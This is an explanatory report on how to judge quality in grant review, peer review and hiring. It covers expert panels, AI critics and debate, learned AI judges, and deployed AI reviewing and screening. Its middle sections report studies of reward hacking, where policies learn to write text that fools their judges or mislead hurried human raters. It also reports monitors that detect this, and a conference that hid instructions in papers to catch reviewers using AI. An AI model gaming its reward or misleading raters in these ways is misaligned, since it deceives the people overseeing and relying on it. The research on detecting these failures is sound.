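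In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment shows only that the experts' estimates converged. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright provides better evidence because the studies it covers mostly used questions with known answers. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of independent judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, and better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one.

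Face-to-face panels have a weaker record in grant review. In a study published in 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels review the same 65 medical proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed with a kappa of 0.23, the same as when the researchers simply averaged each panel's individual scores without discussion. Discussion didn't bring the mock NIH panels into closer agreement with each other either.

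Discussion can still help when people know different facts. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five agree on answers. Averaging the answers of just four groups gave a better estimate than averaging thousands of individual ones. A funder could do the same by holding several small, separate panels instead of one large one. Disagreement between the panels would also show how much of each panel's consensus was specific to that panel.

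### Critiques and evidence from an AI

Raters miss faults because they are busy or lack expertise, so an AI that points out faults should help. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws in it. Two years later, the company tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Some of the test programs contained bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted, and CriticGPT caught more of these than paid human reviewers did. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

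Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's help are useful to raters checking whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, showing raters the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, versus 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but lowered it below the unaided level where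 the AI was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full output reduced it. A developer therefore has to keep retesting an assistant, because one that helps new raters may make experienced ones less accurate.

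All these tests had answers to check against. Without such answers, an assistant's influence on raters can look like an improvement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, a task on which people often disagree. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about vaccines and health. Without help, their majority vote included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%.

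The people who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and agreed with one another more. GPT-4's accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when measured against the assisted labels, although the model hadn't changed. Raters found one theme, making decisions based on data, in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. Some of the new labels may have been right, since people overlook things, but the raters' confidence and agreement aren't evidence of that. A developer who gives raters an assistant should have other people rate a random sample without it and test the model on that sample.

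### Two models arguing before a human judge

Raters who see only one set of suggestions have nothing to compare it with. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In one such experiment, from 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the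 judge answer alone. The most encouraging results may therefore not apply to a grant reviewer, who has the whole proposal.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. With the single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

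Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as "mirror life", and had about half their judges start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it close to 50%. The debate group started unusually low, so part of its gain may be the drift back towards 50% expected from people who were guessing.

Other people in the study read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When the researchers instead combined judges' independent verdicts, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. As with grant panels, discussion had no benefit over voting.

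### Debates about questions that divide people

A debate over a fact should bring the judge closer to the truth, but it is less clear what a debate should do when no answer is correct. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a fifth model as the judge. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. The researchers suspect this mostly reflects the judge's prior views, though that side may have had the better arguments.

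The debates also had flaws that a developer would want to fix. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage in all but one of the pairings. Debaters who could choose a side after reading a description of the judge often dropped their earlier answer and defended the one the judge seemed likely to favour. Models won more often when defending their earlier answers, but another AI judge rated their arguments as clearer when they argued against those answers. If people react the same way, a rater who rewards clarity will sometimes reward the side that the model would otherwise reject.

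Replacing the human judge with a model creates another problem. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people and gave five models the option of staying neutral. The table shows how often the models stayed neutral on 100 controversial questions from a debating website.

| Model | Answering the question | Comparing two opposing answers | Judging a debate |
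|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 38% |

These models are old, and picking a winner isn't quite the same as taking a side, because one answer may just argue its case better. But training doesn't preserve that distinction. If an AI judge picks a winner on nearly every question that divides people, the policy learns to take sides, even though the judge would label those questions debatable if asked directly.

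### Asking what matters instead of who wins

A developer can also ask people which considerations should guide a verdict. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a method for this called moral graph elicitation. The researchers tried it on 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation.

1. Participants chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do.
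2. GPT-4 interviewed them about how the chatbot should respond. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.
3. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a "values card", a short list of things to look for when making such a choice. One person might look for ways to support the girl's own decision, and another for people with more life experience whom she could talk to. Participants could edit their card until it seemed right.
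4. They then read stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most people agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.
5. An algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages then ranked the values. A value does well if arrows lead to it from other values that do well.

The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph. Women who had considered an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had given these women extra weight. This is an encouraging sign that the method can find relevant experience, but it is a single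 example.

A journal could use such interviews to fill in the vague parts of a rubric. If asked about her past choices, an editor who wants "timely" papers might say she looks for a dispute the result would settle or a new instrument that makes an old question answerable. A model can learn to look for those. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on their graph, so they didn't know whether doing so would lead to better answers.

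The stories are the method's weak point. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could test this by writing an equally convincing story for the reverse change and showing each version to half of the participants. If most people approve of both changes, the arrows reflect the storytelling more than the values.

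### Did the assistant inform the rater or persuade her?

The same worry applies to critics and debaters. A rater may change a score because a critic or debater pointed out a real fault, or because it was fluent and sounded confident, and she may not know which. Developers can find out by varying the position it argues for and whether that position is right.

One way is to plant flaws. Suppose a funder takes 20 sound proposals and makes a second version of each without the comparison group. Some raters see the sound version and some the flawed one. Half of each group also reads a critique claiming that the proposal has no comparison group, which is false for the sound version. The average scores out of 10 might look like this:

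| Version | Without the critique | With the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Sound | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The critique lowers the flawed version's score by 2 points and the sound version's by 1.5, although anyone who checked the sound version could see that the comparison group was there. Only the half-point difference depends on the flaw being real, so the 2-point drop alone would overstate how much the critique helps. The funder could then try an assistant that quotes the relevant passage and see whether the gap widens. Planting flaws works only for defects that somebody can insert and verify, so it can't show whether an assistant improves a rater's sense of which research is exciting.

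Another design gives both sides equally strong help, because a single adviser can also persuade judges of wrong answers. When Rahman and colleagues' single adviser argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of the judges ended up agreeing with it if it was right, and 51% if it was wrong. The comparison is rough, because the judges whose first answers were wrong may have differed from the others, but it suggests that much of the adviser's influence did not depend on whether it was right. In the debates, where an opponent could reply, mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% with the single adviser.

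The design also works when there is no correct answer. A developer can have an assistant argue for proposal A to some raters and for proposal B to others. If A wins 70% of the votes when the assistant supports it and 30% when it supports B, the assistant's choice of side is deciding the result. If A wins about 60% either way, the raters are judging the proposals. Showing every rater both arguments may then cancel out the persuasion, provided the assistant argues both sides equally well, but it may also cancel out the help. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing fact-checks, the raters did no better or worse than unaided ones, and may have ignored the fact-checks.

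Having raters score the same proposals again after a few weeks, this time without the assistant, can show whether its effect on their judgment lasts. A control group that never had the assistant's help rates the proposals again too. The effect may have faded if the assistant's critique merely sounded authoritative, but if it identified a missing comparison group, a rater can look at the proposal again and see that the group is still missing. Re-rating also measures how noisy the ratings are.

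People can remember a conclusion long after forgetting why they accepted it, so a lasting change in the rater's score doesn't prove that the critique informed her. The developer should also ask her to find the fault in the proposal herself. If she can't, her original score is probably the better label.

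## Does a learned judge hold up when another model is trained to please it?

An AI judge trained on careful human ratings can be accurate, but developers measure that accuracy on items that nobody wrote to get a high score from it. When developers use the judge's scores as the reward for training another model, that model shifts towards outputs the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

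### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a policy writes referee reports and a judge accepts or rejects them. At first, 10% of the reports are good, 5% are bad but cite an impressive-sounding statistical test that doesn't exist, and 85% are bad in ordinary ways. The judge accepts the good reports and those that cite the fake test, and rejects the rest, so its accuracy is 95%. If training makes all the accepted reports more probable in the same proportion, until the policy writes nothing else, a third of the reports will cite the fake test. The judge's accuracy on the policy's reports will then be 67%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

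Harder tasks make this worse. If only 1% of the policy's early reports are good and 5% cite the fake test, the judge is still right 95% of the time at first, but after training 83% of the reports will cite the fake test.

The same number of errors would do much less harm if they were random, because a policy can't learn to cause random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

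Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaws a policy would exploit by multiplying how often it produced each flaw before training by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 training runs against seven judges of mathematical answers. The flaw it exploited first had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, and the less accurate one in one of three.

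The researchers had taught the policies these flaws beforehand, because the original model rarely produced them. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. A developer can use the same calculation before training by sampling the policy's outputs, looking for flaws, and checking which flaws the judge accepts.

### Policies that fooled the gold standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimised harder against a small model, its score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of several samples, the gold score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting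 model and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025).

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on those scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies.

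| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (alpha) | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Poor by the end |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Poor by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 0.86 | Poor by the end |
| 4 billion, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Very high |
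| 8 billion, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Very high |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict these differences. Most policies eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline in gold scores but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

The very high scores were also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that the policy no longer did what users asked. Instead, it consistently wrote text that misled the judge into approving the reply. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help.

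The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time, which ranked the small model above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other base models scored lower there. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence of good writing unless someone has read the outputs.

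Judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning may also have picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that fooled one could also fool the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer using the gold judge to monitor training would have seen steady improvement.

### Early gains and late collapse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked an evaluator a general question about each output, such as "Is the answer correct?", and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. In their main experiment, a small model solved school mathematics problems and served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with repetition and empty assurances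 that the conclusion had to be right.

Still, a learned judge can reward qualities that an answer key misses. The researchers also trained models that were shown the correct answer with each problem, then tested them with wrong answers instead. Models rewarded for correctness had learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the question mostly ignored the wrong answers and got over 80% of the problems right.

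A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known bias at a time. One AI judge scored each output against a rubric, and a second added a bonus if the output contained certain words, a blessing or self-praise, or used a particular format. They used the first judge's score to measure quality.

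Policies exploited the planted bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset. The exploitation became visible after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature had often accompanied good answers early in training, though six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

On HealthBench, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, the untrained model scored 42.8, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. On a test of following instructions, self-praise lowered the score from 33.3 to 23.7. Yet the self-praising model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the model trained without a planted bias (10.5 against 8.5), so the AI judge on that test didn't detect the damage either.

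### Human approval without correctness

A reward model trained on people's preferences can teach a policy to exploit human weaknesses, even though people would probably notice many of the tricks that fool AI judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long stories, and ten minutes to check each of its programs. Reinforcement learning raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right. People also became more likely to accept wrong outputs, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. For the programs, the reward came from two simple tests, chosen to mimic a hurried human check.

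A later test casts doubt on the story results. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the stories. When the new test used full stories, a newer base model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The test covered only one of the three original setups and didn't repeat the human study. Its researchers accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but think the original study probably exaggerated the effect.

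The correction suggests that this danger is greatest when a model doesn't have the full story, because it then can't earn approval by finding the right answer, only by making its answer sound convincing. Grant review is often similar, because neither the model that drafts a proposal nor the judge that scores it can tell in advance whether the experiment will work.

### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rentschler and Roberts note that a developer can avoid the collapse by watching accuracy on held-out problems, but this requires an answer key. Without one, the developer has to look for signs of exploitation in the outputs. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares outputs from early and late in training. The agent was not told which bias they had planted, but it detected exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on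 average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, so the agent may do worse when several biases overlap.

Mixing in a little checkable data can also help. Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer to 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable through the longer training. With 1%, it fell only slightly. But in a study described by Gupta and Joshi, where the policy had a trick that always earned a reward, preventing collapse required a perfect checker at every second training step, and the policy still kept using the trick.

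A developer training a policy to write referee reports could mix in proposals with planted flaws and reward reports that find them. This would tie only part of the reward to a known answer. The policy could learn to spot missing comparison groups and still exploit the judge's preferences in its comments on how important the research is.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged four evaluators, the reward became smoother but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

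In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) got better results by using the disagreement between two judges. Training on a plain average of their scores gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the results from training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised it to 0.347. With another pair of judges, ignoring disagreements and giving more weight to the more confident judge gave a score of 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On a science test with an answer key, the gain wasn't statistically significant.

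The HealthBench gain may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers chose the cut-off for disagreement using some of the test prompts, and nearby cut-offs did worse than keeping every answer. Dropping answers on which the judges disagree can also remove cases where one judge correctly spotted a problem that the other missed. In grant review, the policy would learn nothing about the proposals that divide reviewers.

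Fresh human ratings address the problem more directly, because they cover the kinds of output the policy has started to produce. Wolf and colleagues simulated this with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the large model compared new outputs from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after three and some overoptimisation remained.

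Keeping the ratings from every round worked best, and so did restarting each policy from the original model, because policies that had already overoptimised were hard to repair. But the simulated rater never tired or learned anything, and it was by definition always right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether new ratings would help when the policy has learned to mislead the raters themselves. In that case, developers would need to give the raters enough time and information to notice that they were being misled.

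### Ranking items and training a generator

A judge is less likely to be exploited when it ranks existing items than when it trains a policy, because the items don't change in response to its scores. It still makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 manuscripts are good and the judge is right about 95% of both the good and the bad ones. It accepts 95 good manuscripts and 45 bad ones, so about a third of what it accepts is bad. An editor can estimate that share by having people read a random sample of the accepted manuscripts, and the estimate will hold for later manuscripts of the same kind. When the judge trains a policy, the estimate goes out of date as the policy changes, so people have to keep reading new outputs.

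A developer who needs written reports can also have the judge pick the best of several drafts instead of training a model against it. Picking the best of 16 drafts gives a KL distance of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, quality collapsed beyond a distance of about 200. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but choosing among a few drafts is clearly much milder than a long training run, though it can still favour a quirk such as length.

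Ranking loses its advantage if authors can test drafts on the judge before they submit. Suppose each weak draft of a proposal has an independent 5% chance of fooling a funder's judge. If an applicant has a language model write 50 weak drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass, and the applicant can submit that one. The funder can make this harder by keeping the judge private and scoring only one version from each applicant. Applicants could still test drafts on a public model, and the strategy that fooled gpt-oss-120b also worked on GPT-4.1.

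## How have AI judges done in hiring, grant review and publishing?

Conferences, funders and employers already use AI judges, although people still make most of the final decisions. Studies of these systems measure agreement with human decisions, later outcomes such as whether a new employee stayed, or the opinions of the people affected. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, authors may find an AI's review of their paper helpful even if the same AI would be bad at choosing which papers to publish.

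### Helping reviewers

In the first large trial, people still judged the papers, and an AI system suggested improvements to their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's reviews to receive feedback. The system used prompted copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had not trained on past reviews. It read each paper and review without the reviewer's scores, then sent its suggestions privately to the reviewer. Most suggestions were to make vague comments more specific.

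Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

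*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference. The trial covered 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed reviewers some use of AI. The organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to reviewers who were not allowed to use AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical.

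This doesn't show that AI has no effect on reviewers' judgment, because even the permissive rule let reviewers use AI only to understand a paper or polish their writing, not to assess the paper. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted using it in ways the rule forbade. To catch offenders, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any AI reading them to include two particular phrases in its review. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of their submissions.

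### Reviews written by an AI

AAAI, a general AI conference, gave every paper in full review an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompted model produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. The model worked through each paper in stages, with access to web search and a tool for running code, and then criticised its own draft. Each review was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. The papers still had human reviewers.

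In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead was for finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). But respondents also thought the AI made more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues. Only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary and everyone knew which review came from the AI, so people's opinions of AI may have affected the ratings.

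The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance badly. The researchers found a similar weakness when they had a language model plant errors in 783 copies of published papers. The table shows how often a review caught the planted error.

| Where the error was | Single prompt | AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
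| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Even the errors about significance were planted, so the experiment didn't test how well the system judges the importance of an honest paper.

Later models have done better against stronger human competition. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 manuscripts with 134 reviews by well-paid experts from a Harvard service that helps academics improve drafts. Among authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated the quality of their expert review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8, again prompted rather than trained for the task, wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 judged the pairs. When GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript, it chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews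 outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. Three former journal editors, who each judged ten pairs without knowing the source, also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews.

This is strong evidence that the model gives better advice than the experts. It is weaker evidence about choosing papers, because the service tells reviewers to help the author rather than focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the advice led to better papers.

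Scientists' ratings of individual criticisms also favour AI, but by a smaller margin. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The comparison may give GPT-5.2 an advantage, because the researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper, which gave it more reason to leave out weak ones. Human reviews contained about nine on average.

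Authors also act on AI advice. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on 31,020 manuscripts posted online, in which AI feedback raised the share revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. ICML and STOC, a theory conference, offered authors feedback from a Google tool before they submitted. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and that 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The second figure is more informative, because a gap in a proof is a fault whatever the author thinks of the feedback.

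### Screening grant proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona screens biomedical proposals with three algorithms trained on past applications, so they predict what earlier panels would have funded. Human reviewers check the proposals the algorithms flag. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round the foundation rejected 76 proposals at this stage and sent 638 to specialists, who funded 34. The screening reduced the specialists' workload by about 11%.

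The foundation says that the rejected proposals had no chance of being selected. If they had been as good as the rest, the specialists would have funded about four of them. The true number is unknown because the specialists never reviewed the rejected proposals, which is known as the selective-labels problem. The foundation could estimate it by sending the specialists a random sample of flagged proposals without telling them which ones were flagged.

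In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that a British funder had tried a much more aggressive version, in which AI eliminated half of the applications in a call for cybersecurity research before any person read them. *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that after a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to look at every application again. The scheme failed because applicants would not accept it. The reassessment could help show whether the AI had picked the right half if CRANE publishes how many rejections it reverses.

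The money came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, which had told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI. The US National Institutes of Health had banned its peer reviewers from using it in 2023, mainly to keep applications confidential. Later that year, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved. These rules restrict individual reviewers, but they don't settle whether a funder may use AI to screen proposals itself.

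Pressure to automate grant review is growing. Applications have multiplied and success rates have fallen, which some people attribute partly to AI making proposals easier to write. In September 2026 UKRI announced changes to its assessment process, partly to speed up decisions and partly in response to generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, counts eight measures in the announcement and notes that UKRI has promised to cut processing times sharply by 2031.

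Spain's innovation agency and its partners tested several combinations of human and AI assessors in a parallel process that had no effect on funding, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *neotec shadow experiment*. Because the official process runs as usual, this design can also provide a human verdict on every proposal that the AI would have rejected.

### Interviewing and ranking applicants

The largest trial in hiring tested an AI as an interviewer and left the judging to people. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel describe their work with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications. The firm randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

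Jabarian and Henkel's first report, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), found that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. Since the last two figures are almost equal, the people hired after AI interviews were about as likely to stay as the others. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. These results are good, but they concern the quality of the AI's questions, not its judgment of the answers.

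*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing an AI judge. It randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job to either ordinary résumé screening or a video interview that an AI conducted and assessed. Human interviewers then met those who advanced, without knowing which route they had taken. About 53% of the candidates from the AI route passed, compared with 29% of those from résumé screening. An interview provides more information than a résumé, which may explain part of the gain. A third group, interviewed by people at the first stage, would have shown how much the AI's judgment contributed.

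Researchers test language models for demographic bias by putting different names on the same résumé. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women slightly higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower ones. The differences would change an applicant's chance of passing a typical cut-off by one to three percentage points. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that match résumés to job descriptions by comparing embeddings, and found a preference for names associated with men. A bias found in one system may be absent or reversed in another, and these models are now old, so an employer should run the same test on the system it uses.

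Hiring models can be biased even without names or résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the employer's current staff played from how random people in its database played, then recommended applicants who played like the staff. Employers typically rejected the rest, about 42% of applications, without further review.

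US regulators become concerned when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all applications, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when the researchers examined each job separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The vendor had tried to remove such differences from every model. The researchers didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, so they couldn't measure how much the employers gained in exchange for these disparities.

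### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with the kind of model that may judge them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had several models rewrite parts of 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common. Each model then compared its own version with the original and with other models' versions. The models mostly preferred their own writing, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

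Few recruiters would defend this preference if they noticed it, because an applicant's choice of writing tool has nothing to do with the job. Unlike most habits that models copy from raters, it depends on which model does the judging. Simple countermeasures, such as combining several models' verdicts, cut the bias by more than half. King and Worthington guarded against the same problem by having a model from one company judge reviews by a model from another, and by testing what happened when the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style.

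### Who answers for a biased judge?

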